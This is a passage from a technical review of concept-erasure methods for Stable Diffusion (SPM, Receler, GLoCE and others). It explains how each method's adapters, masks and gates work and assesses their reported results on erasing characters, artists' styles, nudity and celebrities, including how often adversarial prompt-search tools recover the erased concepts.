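This could well be true. CLIP compares the text with the whole picture, so an adapter that damages the background can lower the score without removing any more of the character. An empty picture, for example, would score very well as an erasure of Mickey. The same group found that ESD, after erasing twenty Disney characters, produced a few nearly empty backgrounds for prompts such as "bird" and "river".

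The error rate is harder to reconcile with their explanation. With both protections on, CLIP assigned 13.5 per cent of the 800 pictures to the surrogate and still matched the other 692 more closely to "Mickey". As with Snoopy, the error rate probably understates the erasure. In the same appendix, Lyu and colleagues call the CLIP score and the error rate "reliable evidence of the efficacy of the erasure", but the score is much less reliable than that if backgrounds can move it by 17 points.

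Selective Amnesia lowered Snoopy's CLIP score by 9.8 points, and Lyu and colleagues concluded from its pictures that the method often fails to erase its target. The full version of SPM lowered Mickey's score by a similar amount, 8.9 points, but they concluded from its pictures that he was gone. The error rates favour SPM, at 13.5 per cent against 0.25 per cent for Selective Amnesia, but neither is high. A fall of this size in the CLIP score can therefore accompany either success or failure, so the claim that SPM erased Mickey depends on the pictures. For the ablation, they show pictures from three of the 80 templates. They report no count by human judges and no results from a detector trained to recognise the character, either of which could have settled whether he was gone.

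On this evidence, SPM clearly weakens Mickey and probably removes him from many pictures, but the ablation does not show that he disappears from nearly all of them.

### Artists' styles and single paintings

SPM did best against ESD when erasing styles. Lyu and colleagues used 20 prompts for each of five painters, generated 20 pictures per prompt, and erased three of the painters one at a time. The last two columns give the range of FIDs for the four painters each adapter was supposed to preserve.

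| Erased style | CLIP score, base model | CLIP score, ESD | CLIP score, SPM | FID of other painters, ESD | FID of other painters, SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 74.01 | 50.64 | 51.80 | 91–124 | 35–62 |
| Picasso | 70.16 | 57.45 | 49.22 | 81–126 | 44–63 |
| Rembrandt | 71.57 | 34.48 | 32.69 | 67–119 | 34–69 |

ESD removed slightly more of Van Gogh's style, and SPM removed more of Picasso's and Rembrandt's. In all three cases, SPM changed the other painters' styles less. The conflict between removal and preservation, which was strong for Snoopy, hardly appears here.

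One reason may be that SPM ran at a higher strength. For styles, Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling γ, so a prompt that names the painter receives twice the full correction. They state that this does not compromise other concepts, but the table shows larger changes to other painters than SPM's Snoopy adapter made to other cartoon characters, whose FIDs were between 19 and 31. The two sets of scores come from different prompts, so part of the gap may not be due to γ. The other painters' CLIP scores fell by at most four points, which suggests that their styles remained recognisable even where individual pictures changed.

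The group also erased single paintings that the base model had memorised. They compared the pictures generated before and after erasure using SSCD, a copy-detection score that is higher for more similar pictures. An adapter for *The Starry Night* lowered that painting's score to 0.09, while Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night* and *Sunflowers* scored 0.87 and 0.84, and Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* scored 0.98. An adapter for Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* lowered that painting's score to 0.04, while his *Red Fuji* scored 0.77. Other works by the same artist changed more than works by different artists, but they remained close to the pictures generated before erasure.

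These results suggest a partial remedy for the "starry night" failure. A developer who anticipates a well-known indirect prompt can train an adapter for it by name, but this does not help with descriptions that nobody anticipated.

### Nudity

Nudity is a hard test for a gate based on names, because many of the I2P prompts that lead to nude pictures do not mention nudity. For example, "a painting of a female model in victorian times, fully body shot" shares no tokens with "nudity", and the text similarity between them is unlikely to be high.

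Lyu and colleagues trained an adapter on the single word "nudity" and generated pictures from all the I2P prompts. NudeNet v3 detected 85.3 per cent fewer exposed body parts in these than in the base model's pictures, the largest reduction among the methods they compared.

They got this result with non-standard settings, training for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000, raising η from 1 to 3, lowering λ from 1,000 to 100 and setting γ to 2. All four changes favour removal. With the lower λ, a departure of 0.01 on the anchors adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 on the target, instead of 0.32. The higher γ makes up for the gate's weak response to prompts that only imply nudity. If γ is a fixed value of 2, the gate no longer distinguishes between prompts; if it is a multiplier, harmless prompts also receive twice their usual correction.

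Lyu and colleagues report COCO-30k scores for their character and style adapters but not for the nudity adapter, so it is unknown how well these settings preserve other concepts. The near-perfect preservation in the Snoopy test may not hold here. The comparison with other methods was also uneven, because SPM used settings chosen for this task while most of the others used their published settings. The group did adjust Safe Latent Diffusion, replacing its original list of 26 unwanted terms with "nudity", which they found worked better on I2P.

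The reduction is still useful in practice. A small adapter trained on one word achieved about the same reduction as ESD, which retrains a large part of the model, though the two groups used different versions of NudeNet.

### Pictures that change when they should not

Lyu and colleagues describe two failures that occur on the original model. In the first, the base model drew something other than Mickey for the prompt "a rendering of the Mickey", so there was nothing to erase. The adapter changed the picture anyway because the prompt contained the name, and the gate always sets γ from the prompt before the picture exists. The harm was slight, since the user was not getting Mickey in either case. It would matter more for a name with several meanings, where the original picture might be exactly what the user wanted.

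In the second failure, the adapter for Mickey visibly altered Minnie Mouse and removed some of what makes her recognisable. Both protections are weak here because the text embedding of her name is close to that of Mickey's, so anchoring seldom picks her and the gate lets most of the correction through. A second protection based on something other than text similarity might have caught what the first one missed.

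Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer meant to erase. Minnie has the same round black ears as Mickey. Lyu and colleagues ask whether erasing Mickey should remove only the character as a whole or also such features wherever they appear, and they note that no agreed standard exists. A company that owns both characters may want the ears removed, but a user who asked for Minnie will see a defect. The sampling rule does little to settle the choice, because a lower α would use more anchors close to Mickey, which would protect Minnie better but also protect other names for Mickey.

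## Receler: protecting other parts of the image and training against reworded prompts

Receler trains its eraser to change only the part of an image where the target concept is forming. If the target is a cat, the eraser should leave a sofa it is sitting on unchanged. Huang and colleagues do this with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the target is. They also train the eraser against embeddings that imitate reworded prompts. Unlike SPM, Receler has no prompt gate, so the eraser runs at full strength on every prompt, and any protection for other concepts has to come from training.

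### How the program makes the mask

The mask comes from the base model's cross-attention layers. When the base model predicts the noise for the target's name, each of these layers scores every pairing of an image region and a token from 0 to 1. The scores for one token form a map of where that token influences the picture. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used such maps to find the parts of a Stable Diffusion picture that correspond to "monkey" and "hat". *MasaCtrl* (2023), an image-editing method, uses them to separate an object from its background, and Receler takes its threshold from *MasaCtrl*.

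The program averages the maps for the concept's word over all layers that use a 16 by 16 grid. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The program turns the averaged grid into a mask by setting each cell to 1 if its average score is at least 0.1, and to 0 otherwise. It then enlarges the mask to the size of each layer that has an eraser and penalises the square of what the eraser adds, but only where the mask is 0.

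Here is a case with two layers, four cells and one number per cell as the eraser's output.

| Cell | Score, first layer | Score, second layer | Average | Mask | Eraser's output | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bottom right | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

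The cat is at the top left, where a large correction adds nothing to the penalty. Nearly all of the 0.26 penalty comes from the much smaller correction at the top right. In a layer with four by four positions, each cell of the mask would cover a block of four positions. Enlarging the mask blends neighbouring values, so the real mask has soft edges.

The eraser's total loss is the erasing loss plus a weight times this penalty. The weight is 0.1 for everyday objects, 1 for I2P's harm categories and 0.01 for nudity, so a developer erasing a new kind of concept has to find a suitable value.

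Receler uses the mask only during training. When someone generates a picture, the eraser has to detect a cat from the image features alone. The only things it learns to leave unchanged are the surroundings in pictures of cats, which often include sofas and grass but rarely dogs or horses. The mask therefore does little to teach the eraser to preserve the concepts that most resemble the target.

### How well attention locates a concept

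Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 generated pictures by hand and compared the outlines with their attention maps. They scored each pair by dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered together. With the best threshold, the average score was between 58 and 65 per cent, depending on the prompts and the objects. At 65 per cent, two regions of equal size share about four fifths of their area. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20 per cent, and a network trained to outline common objects scored 84 per cent on those objects.

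Receler's masks are probably rougher than those of Tang and colleagues, who added up maps from all layers and denoising steps and found that all of them helped. Receler uses a single step and one grid size. Tang and colleagues also set the threshold relative to the highest score in each map, so some part of the picture always passes. Receler's published rule uses a fixed threshold of 0.1. If every score falls below that, the mask is empty and the penalty applies to everything the eraser does.

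*Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, criticises editing methods of this type for relying too heavily on precise masks. The criticism applies more directly to methods that use a mask during generation than to Receler, where a bad mask spoils one training step among many and only recurring errors affect what the eraser learns. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes a method that thresholds attention maps in much the same way during generation and replaces the masked area of the partly generated image with random noise, so a misplaced mask damages that image. Lee's gated module also acts during generation, and removes only the target's region when other concepts share the image.

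*Mosaic* (2026) supports the idea behind the mask. It compared a base model with versions in which a low-rank adapter had erased one concept, using pictures that contained several targets. Each version's predictions differed from the base model's mainly where the erased concept appeared, especially in the early and middle steps. An eraser that acts only in that region can therefore achieve most of the erasure. But this evidence comes from pictures that contain the target, and much of the damage to other concepts occurs in pictures without it.

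### Concepts that have no region

A painter's style fills the whole canvas, so there is no background to protect. If the scores for "Van Gogh" exceed the threshold everywhere, the mask covers the whole picture and the penalty disappears. If the scores are too spread out for any to reach the threshold, the penalty discourages every correction, including those that remove the style. If only some patches pass, training favours removing the style from those patches alone.

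Attention for descriptive words spreads in this way. Tang and colleagues found that attention for adjectives extends far beyond the nouns they describe, and that changing only the adjective altered the entire picture even when they held the layout fixed. *RegionRoute* (2026), a method for applying a style to one object, trains the style word's attention to match that object's outline, which suggests that the attention would not match it without training.

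Huang and colleagues show pictures in which Receler has removed Van Gogh's style, so the eraser can work on styles. The mask probably contributes little to this, because a style isn't confined to one patch of the image. Violence and hate pose the same problem, because they often depend on how the people and objects in a scene relate to each other.

### Training against reworded prompts

Listing every possible rewording of "cat" to train the eraser on would be impractical, so Huang and colleagues have the program search for embeddings on which the eraser still fails. Training alternates between two steps, each with its own loss.

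The first step freezes the eraser and trains a few extra vectors attached to the target's text embedding. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction of the model with the eraser, given the extended embedding, and the prediction of the base model, given only the target's name. This loss is low when the extra vectors have revived the concept. The second step freezes those vectors and trains the eraser on the extended embedding, using the erasing loss and the mask penalty.

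In the earlier example, the base model predicted 0.5 for "a cat" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, so with η = 1 the eraser's training target was −0.1. Once the eraser reaches −0.1 for the plain name, the first step searches for vectors that bring the prediction back towards 0.5, and might get it to 0.4. The second step trains the eraser until the extended embedding also gives about −0.1, so the next search has to find different vectors.

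The extra vectors need not correspond to real words, so the search can cover more than a list of synonyms would. But they always accompany the target's name, so the eraser never trains on a text that leaves the name out. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that methods of this kind also fail to capture the full range of the target concept because they search with only a few samples.

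The search also takes a lot of computing time, because Receler adjusts its vectors 50 times for each update of the eraser. *AEGIS* (2026), a later method, uses only one search step and still takes nearly twice as long to compute as ordinary erasure.

### Ten everyday objects

Huang and colleagues' main test used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained a separate eraser for each class and asked ChatGPT for 50 varied prompts per class, many of which never name the object. After each erasure, they generated 150 pictures from the prompts for the erased class and 50 from those for each of the other nine. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then checked whether each picture contained the object its prompt described. They also ran a simpler test with the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name.

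The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector found the object, averaged over the ten erasures. Forget-Me-Not is an earlier method that trains the model to reduce its attention to the target's words.

| Method | Erased class, plain prompt | Erased class, reworded prompts | Other classes, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92.9 | 83.1 | 87.4 |
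| Concept Ablation | 88.5 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| ESD | 17.1 | 39.9 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 42.4 | 81.6 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Receler is only about two points better than ESD and UCE on plain prompts, but on reworded prompts the detector finds the erased object more than twice as often with either of them as with Receler. Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation keep the other classes almost intact, but they also leave most of the target.

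Receler's results vary widely by class. After it erased cats, the detector found a cat in one of the 150 pictures. After it erased automobiles, the detector still found an automobile in 62.0 per cent of pictures. Without this class, Receler's average would be 12.7 per cent. Automobiles were also the hardest class for ESD and UCE, at 81.3 and 79.3 per cent. Cars go by many names and appear in street scenes whether or not the prompt asks for them, which may explain the high rates for all three methods. Even when the prompt was simply "A photo of" an automobile, Receler's rate was 46.7 per cent, so rewording is only part of the problem.

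The other nine classes lost 0.4 points when airplanes were erased and 2.2 when ships were erased, but 7.5 for cats, 10.0 for deer and 12.7 for dogs. Six of the ten classes are animals, so this is what one would expect if training with the mask protects backgrounds more than similar-looking classes. UCE preserved the other classes better than Receler did when cats, deer or dogs were erased.

The dog eraser's average loss of 12.7 points over nine classes adds up to 114 points, more than any one class can lose, so the eraser must have harmed at least two of them. Huang and colleagues conclude from sample pictures that erasing dogs does not affect cats, which may be true. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) later included Receler in a study of damage to non-target concepts.

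A detector is also a lenient test of preservation, because any picture with a recognisable horse passes, however much the horse has changed. Lyu and colleagues tested SPM more strictly by comparing pictures from before and after erasure, so Receler's 82.1 per cent cannot be compared with SPM's FID scores.

In the sample pictures, the model often replaces the target with something that suits the scene, although no replacement is specified in training. For a prompt describing two white puppies, it drew two people in white furry clothes and gloves. This counts as successful erasure, but the picture may not be acceptable to the user.

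### What each part contributes

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on reworded prompts with parts of Receler left out.

| Version | Erased class (%) | Other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Eraser alone | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| Eraser and mask | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Eraser and adversarial training | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| All three | 17.6 | 82.1 |

The mask improves both columns. As expected, it protects other classes by limiting what the eraser may change, but it also lowers detection of the erased class by 8.6 points. Detection likely falls because the mask stops the eraser from reducing its loss by altering the background, so the eraser has to work on the object itself.

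SPM's protections had the opposite effect, reducing the measured removal of Mickey by about two thirds. The contrast is partly due to the different measures, since damage to the background lowers a CLIP score but hardly affects an object detector. The mask also has an advantage because it never requires the eraser to preserve anything inside the target's region, whereas SPM's anchors can include texts that evoke the target.

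Without the mask, adversarial training removes more of the target but lowers the score for other classes from 77.4 to 76.2 per cent. If each version generated 4,500 pictures of other classes, as the design implies, chance would often produce a difference of about a point. Adding the mask to adversarial training has a much clearer effect, raising the score by 5.9 points, compared with 2.4 points without adversarial training. The adversarial search keeps producing new embeddings that the eraser must suppress, and without a mask the eraser can suppress them by changing the whole picture.

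Later methods still face this conflict. In the tests of *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), DUO and STEREO resisted attempts to recover nudity more strongly than the paper's own method, but did significantly more damage to other content. *AEGIS* includes a step to reduce the harm that adversarial training does to other concepts, but the resulting model is still less useful overall than the original.

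Another ablation varied the length of the search. With 50 adjustments of the vectors per round, the detector found the erased class in 17.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 24.9 per cent for 10 adjustments and 23.3 per cent for 100. The detection rate for the other classes stayed within a point of 82 per cent. It is odd that 100 adjustments gave a weaker eraser than 50, and some of the variation may be luck. Huang and colleagues chose 50 because it did best on these same test prompts, so the 17.6 per cent figure probably slightly overstates how well Receler erases. Even the worst of the three settings is 15 points better than ESD.

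### Inappropriate pictures and nudity

On I2P, a set of ordinary users' prompts, Huang and colleagues counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9 per cent with the base model to 27.0 with Receler, compared with 31.3 for UCE, 32.8 for ESD and 33.7 for Safe Latent Diffusion. However, Safe Latent Diffusion produced fewer hateful pictures than Receler (22.5 per cent against 28.6), and UCE produced fewer sexual ones (25.5 against 29.4).

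Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision reports that Receler cut NudeNet's nudity detections from 743 to 115, or by 85 per cent. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall from 870 to 353, or 59 per cent. The base model's count differs between the two versions, so some of the gap must come from how the images were generated or counted, not from the eraser.

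The earlier version also lists the detections by body part. Armpits, bellies and feet made up about half of the base model's total and 199 of the 353 that remained with Receler. Detections of female breasts fell from 215 to 46, proportionally more than the total did. Detections of male genitalia fell only from 69 to 51, though Gandikota and colleagues had found false positives in this category.

### Prompts found by machine

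Some programs search for prompts that make a model generate a concept that was erased from it. Researchers use these programs to test erasure and report the failure rate, which is the percentage of the resulting images that show the concept.

Huang and colleagues used one such tool, Prompting4Debugging, on the ten object classes. Receler failed on 13.7 per cent of the pictures, against 48.1 for ESD and 53.8 for UCE. ESD and UCE failed more often on these prompts than on ChatGPT's rewordings, while Receler failed slightly less often. This is probably because Receler was trained against similar attacks, since Huang and colleagues modelled the settings of their training search on this tool. The result shows that the training worked against the kind of attack it imitates, but is weaker evidence about other kinds.

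The nudity results support this caution. Receler's failure rate was 1.1 per cent on one set of machine-found prompts and 31.2 per cent on another, so quoting only the first figure would make the problem look almost solved. On the second set, Receler still did better than ESD (54.3 per cent) and UCE (51.9 per cent).

For violence, the failure rate was 59.2 per cent. Violence takes many visual forms, from a fist fight to a bombed street, and a short target name covers only some of them. It also has no clear region for the mask to mark. On the ordinary I2P prompts for violence, Receler reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 46.3 to 27.1 per cent, so a respectable score on user prompts does not reliably predict how well an eraser resists a deliberate search.

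Anyone claiming that an eraser is robust therefore needs to name both the concept and the set of prompts. Even then, the failure rate on a fixed set is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, because the attacker can search for new prompts and try more than one. If each attempt had an independent 31.2 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in thirty if the chance were 1.1 per cent.

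## Combining adapters and moving them to other models

SPM and Receler train a separate module for each concept, so a service that blocks twenty characters must run twenty modules at once. If the service offers five versions of Stable Diffusion, the same modules should ideally work on all of them.

### Adding corrections and averaging them

With several SPM adapters attached, a layer's output is

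y = Wx + γ₁(v_reg,1 · x) v_sig,1 + γ₂(v_reg,2 · x) v_sig,2 + …

with one term for each erased concept. Each γ is the gate value that measures how closely the prompt matches that adapter's target.

Suppose the first adapter erases Mickey and has the vectors from the earlier example, v_reg = (1, −1) and v_sig = (−2, 0.5). For Mickey's pattern (3, 1), it adds (−4, 1). A second adapter, for Snoopy, has v_reg = (1, −2) and v_sig = (1, −1). Its dot product with Mickey's pattern is 3 − 2 = 1, so at full strength it would add (1, −1). If the similarity of the names sets its gate to 0.6, it adds (0.6, −0.6), and the total correction is (−3.4, 0.4). Snoopy's adapter partly undoes Mickey's erasure. If its v_sig had the opposite sign, it would strengthen the erasure. Training each adapter alone does not control which of these happens.

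On an unrelated prompt, every gate is low but none is fully closed. Suppose twenty adapters each apply a fifth of a correction of the same size. The total is four full corrections if they all point the same way, but only about 0.9 of one if they are at right angles to one another, because then the squares of their lengths add up. Corrections in one layer also change the input to the next, so the adapters affect each other in ways that the sum for a single layer does not capture. Lyu and colleagues expected some entanglement of this kind and gave it as a reason for adding the gate.

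Huang and colleagues combine Receler's erasers by averaging their outputs. This keeps the total correction from growing as erasers are added, but it weakens each one. In the earlier example, the base model predicted 0.5 for "a cat", and the eraser learned to lower this by 0.6, to −0.1. Suppose the other erasers ignore cats and the network responds in proportion to the correction. With two erasers, the prediction is then 0.2, the same as for the empty prompt. With three it is 0.3, and with twenty it is 0.47, close to the original 0.5. Multiplying the average by the number of erasers would restore their strength, but that is the same as summing them, so the total correction could grow again. Huang and colleagues show sample pictures from combined erasers but no measurements, so it is unclear how many erasers can be combined before the targets return.

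### One, two and three characters

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy alone, then Snoopy and Mickey, then Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob. For each stage, the table gives the FID between old and new pictures of "legislator" and the FID between old and new pictures of Pikachu.

| Method | Legislator, one erased | Legislator, two | Legislator, three | Pikachu, one erased | Pikachu, two | Pikachu, three |
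|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 7.40 | 16.03 | 20.66 | 18.61 | 26.69 | 33.19 |
| ESD | 55.18 | 64.74 | 73.96 | 72.18 | 114.25 | 137.23 |
| Concept Ablation | 55.74 | 56.17 | 55.72 | 71.22 | 105.43 | 102.79 |
| Selective Amnesia | 47.42 | 151.94 | 185.29 | 42.95 | 129.52 | 167.79 |

SPM changes both concepts far less than the other methods, but its side effects still accumulate. Its score for "legislator" nearly triples, while ESD's rises by a third from a much higher start. The altered pictures still show legislators. After three erasures, CLIP failed to recognise a legislator in 8.75 per cent of SPM's pictures, compared with 8.88 per cent for the base model, 18 per cent for ESD and 57.5 per cent for Selective Amnesia. SPM's COCO-30k FID rose only from 13.24 to 13.26.

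Adding a second adapter harms some concepts more than others. For "legislator", the FID was 7.40 with Snoopy's adapter, 10.67 with Mickey's and 16.03 with both, which is close to the sum of the two. For SpongeBob, the figures were 30.75, 36.02 and 36.52, so using both adapters was only slightly worse than using Mickey's alone. This may be because SpongeBob is also a cartoon character, and the two adapters alter many of the same features.

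Mickey's scores suggest that adapters also affect each other's targets. His CLIP score was 71.94 in the base model, 71.52 with only Snoopy's adapter and 63.04 with only his own. With both adapters it fell to 52.04, much further than the separate effects would predict. Adding Mickey's adapter to Snoopy's barely changed Snoopy's score, which went from 55.48 to 55.11. This asymmetry is odd, and the two tests of Mickey may have used adapters with different training, so this is only weak evidence of interaction.

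The adapters hardly interfered when erasing single paintings, which is an easier test. With adapters for *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and *The Starry Night* both attached, the copy-detection scores for those paintings were 0.07 and 0.08. Monet's *Water Lilies*, which neither adapter targets, scored 0.89, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 when only one adapter was attached.

Adapters for different kinds of concept also work together in the sample pictures. For the prompt "A comic of Snoopy: 'Sailing out of the sea'", the base model produces a page of several panels. With the adapter for "comic", it produces a single panel of Snoopy, and adding the adapter for Snoopy removes him too.

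The largest demonstration covers twenty Disney characters, including Mickey and Stitch. In sample images from Lyu and colleagues, other subjects stay largely intact as adapters are added, but the paper gives no FID or recognition rate for the twenty-adapter model. The scores for one to three characters don't reliably predict the FID at twenty, since the second adapter added 8.6 to the FID for "legislator" and the third added 4.6.

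### Training and running costs

An SPM adapter takes 1.2 GPU-hours to train, and a developer can then use it on any number of compatible models. Each adapter adds 0.15 seconds to the 3 seconds the model normally takes to generate an image, so twenty adapters double the time to 6 seconds. Twenty adapters add only about one per cent to the model's size.

Lyu and colleagues calculate the GPU time needed to erase twenty concepts from five models and generate 60 images with each model. SPM needs 24 GPU-hours for training and half an hour to generate the 300 images. ESD needs 70.25 GPU-hours in total, Concept Ablation 40.25 and Selective Amnesia 4,100.25, with nearly all of that time spent on training separately for each model.

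Counting so few images understates how much GPU time SPM would use in a busy service. Its training saves 46 GPU-hours compared with ESD, but it spends an extra 3 seconds on every image. That extra time cancels the saving after 55,200 images across the five models, or after 19,200 in the comparison with Concept Ablation. With only one model to protect, SPM uses more GPU time from the start, because ESD can erase the twenty concepts in 14 GPU-hours. Folding the adapters into the weights would remove the delay, but also the gate. SPM makes most sense for an operator who has many models or a list of concepts that keeps changing, or who will accept more GPU time per image for better preservation.

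### Moving an adapter to another model

People who fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.4 or a closely related model usually keep its architecture, so every layer has the same number of inputs and outputs and the adapter's vectors fit. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only slightly, so a pattern that indicated Mickey in v1.4 should still indicate him in the fine-tuned model.

If Mickey's pattern shifts from (3, 1) to (3.2, 0.9), its dot product with v_reg = (1, −1) rises from 2 to 2.3, and the adapter applies a slightly larger correction. If fine-tuning moves the pattern to (2, 1.5), the dot product falls to 0.5, and the adapter applies a quarter of its original correction. SPM's training doesn't guarantee the first outcome, so an operator has to test each model.

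Lyu and colleagues moved adapters from v1.4 to v1.5 and to three community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. They show sample pictures in which the targets are gone and other subjects are preserved, but report no scores for these four models. When they erased cats from the community models, the cats disappeared or turned into people. Cats drawn with human bodies often became people who still had cat ears, perhaps because these models associate cat ears more with people than with cats.

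The nudity adapter was less reliable. On a community model, it failed to clothe the figures at a strength of 1, and Lyu and colleagues had to raise the strength to 2. They had also used 2 for nudity on v1.4, so moving the adapter to another model may not be the only reason it failed at 1.

Fine-tuning towards the unwanted content would make such a failure more likely. Suppose the empty prompt gives a prediction of 0.2, and an adapter trained on v1.4 learned to lower the concept's prediction from 0.5 to −0.1. If the community model predicts 0.9 for the same concept, the same correction lowers it only to 0.3, which is still above 0.2. Doubling the correction lowers it to −0.3. Lyu and colleagues concede that the nudity adapter does not yet meet their expectations for a safe service.

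Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL use text embeddings of a different length, so the vectors from v1.4 do not fit their cross-attention layers. The SPM paper's images from these models show that the design works on them, but a developer has to train new adapters. The abstract's claim that SPM erases concepts "from most DMs at once" therefore holds at best for models with the same layout.

### GLoCE: a gate for each region of the image

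SPM's gate sets one strength for the whole prompt. If the prompt is "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", Musk's adapter runs at full strength across the picture, and only its training protects Seyfried. GLoCE, short for gated low-rank adaptation for concept erasure, decides separately for each region. Lee, Lim and Chun, in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented it at the CVPR conference in 2025. They attach it to the outputs of the network's layers, where it computes

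(1 − s(X)) X + s(X)(PX + b)

Here X is the list of numbers a layer produces for one region, and s(X) is the gate, a value between 0 and 1. The module leaves X unchanged when the gate is 0 and replaces it with PX + b when the gate is 1.

GLoCE requires no iterative training. The developer generates a few pictures of the target and of a replacement, such as an unspecified person, and records the lists of numbers that the network computes internally. A single pass yields thousands of these lists. For each concept, the program calculates the average list and the main directions in which the lists vary. Lee and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the variation, so the module can be small.

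To compute PX + b, the program subtracts the target's average from X and removes the part along the target's main directions. It keeps only the part of the remainder along the replacement's main directions, then adds the replacement's average. A factor η, which is 1 for celebrities, scales the result.

In an example with two numbers per region, the target's average is (4, 1), and its lists vary mainly in the first number. The replacement's average is (1, 1), and its lists vary mainly in the second. For a region with X = (5, 2), subtracting the target's average leaves (1, 1). Removing the first number leaves (0, 1), which lies entirely along the replacement's direction, and adding the replacement's average gives (1, 2). For celebrities, Lee and colleagues remove 16 directions and keep two, in layers that can have 640 numbers per region, so an erased face ends up close to the replacement's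 average.

The gate compares the region with a broader category, such as "a celebrity". It subtracts the category's average from the region's vector, X, takes the part of the difference that lies along the direction distinguishing the target, and squares its length. If the category's average is (2, 1) and the first number distinguishes the target, a region with the vector (5, 2) scores (5 − 2)² = 9.

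The threshold is calculated from pictures of similar concepts. It equals the mean of the highest region score in each picture plus 2.5 times the variance of those scores. If the highest scores in pictures of other celebrities are 3, 4 and 5, the threshold is about 5.7. The region that scored 9 is above the threshold, so it is replaced. Another person's face at (4, 1) scores only 4, so it stays. The gate reaches 0.99 at just 0.0025 above the threshold, so it works almost like a switch, unlike SPM's gate.

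### What GLoCE achieves

Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities and tested the result with 600 prompts that each named one of them together with someone else. They kept only prompts for which a celebrity detector was more than 99 per cent confident about the base model's picture. The table shows how often the detector recognised each person after the erasure. MACE trains a low-rank adapter for each concept and merges all the adapters into the model's weights.

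| Method | Erased celebrity (%) | Other celebrity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 17.17 | 13.17 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 20.67 |
| MACE | 9.50 | 81.83 |
| GLoCE without its gate | 0.67 | 74.83 |
| GLoCE | 1.17 | 95.17 |

GLoCE's gate improves preservation by 20 points and weakens erasure by half a point, a much better trade-off than SPM's gate achieved in the Mickey ablation. The results depend on the threshold, however. Adding 0.5 times the variance when setting the threshold lowers recognition of the other celebrity to 80.17 per cent. Adding five times the variance raises it to 97.83 per cent, but the erased person still appears in 6.5 per cent of pictures.

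On prompts that named only one person, the detector recognised 88.38 per cent of the celebrities whom GLoCE was meant to preserve, compared with 90.86 per cent for the base model. Celebrities suit this design because a face occupies one region and a dedicated detector can check the result. The comparison did not include SPM or Receler.

GLoCE reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in the I2P pictures from 743 to 8. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested Receler from the same baseline, with identical counts for every body part, and Receler reduced the total to 115. The shared baseline makes these results more comparable than most in this field, but GLoCE erased twelve keywords and Receler only one.

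GLoCE blocked every attempt by Ring-A-Bell, a tool that generates adversarial prompts. A second tool, UnlearnDiff, still recovered nudity in 39.44 per cent of its attempts against GLoCE, compared with 66.90 per cent against MACE. GLoCE's gate responds to image features, so it does not depend on a name in the prompt, but an attacker can still look for prompts that produce nudity without opening the gate.

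Lee and colleagues also applied GLoCE to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, instead of a U-Net. In their sample pictures of two celebrities, GLoCE changed the target and preserved the other person better than ESD did. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, another transformer-based generator, process text and image together and lack the separate cross-attention layers that Receler's erasers are placed after. GLoCE needs only the output of a layer, so it could plausibly work on FLUX too, but the Stable Diffusion 3 result doesn't demonstrate this because FLUX is a different network.

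Other methods also set the strength inside the network. *ActErase* (Sun et al., 2026) describes AdaVD, which adjusts the erasure for each token within each cross-attention layer. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that runs the network twice at each denoising step. The first pass measures how strongly each position in the image attends to words that still carry the target concept, and the second reduces that attention in proportion. For example, if only one word carries the target and a position's attention to it is 0.7, the method multiplies that attention by 0.3, leaving 0.21. An attention of 0.1 falls only to 0.09. The extra pass adds computation for every image, even if the developer erases only one concept.

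*Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that methods that act only on the target's region still weaken related concepts. GLoCE's loss of about 2.5 points on other celebrities is small but consistent with this.

### Concept Pinpoint Eraser: only the strongest gate acts

An earlier method from the same laboratory deals more directly with accumulating corrections. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, first explain why a fixed change to the weights disturbs other concepts. Let D be the matrix added to the weights. For the tokens of some other concept, the average squared change in the layer's output is

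σ² × (sum of the squared entries of D) + (squared length of Dμ)

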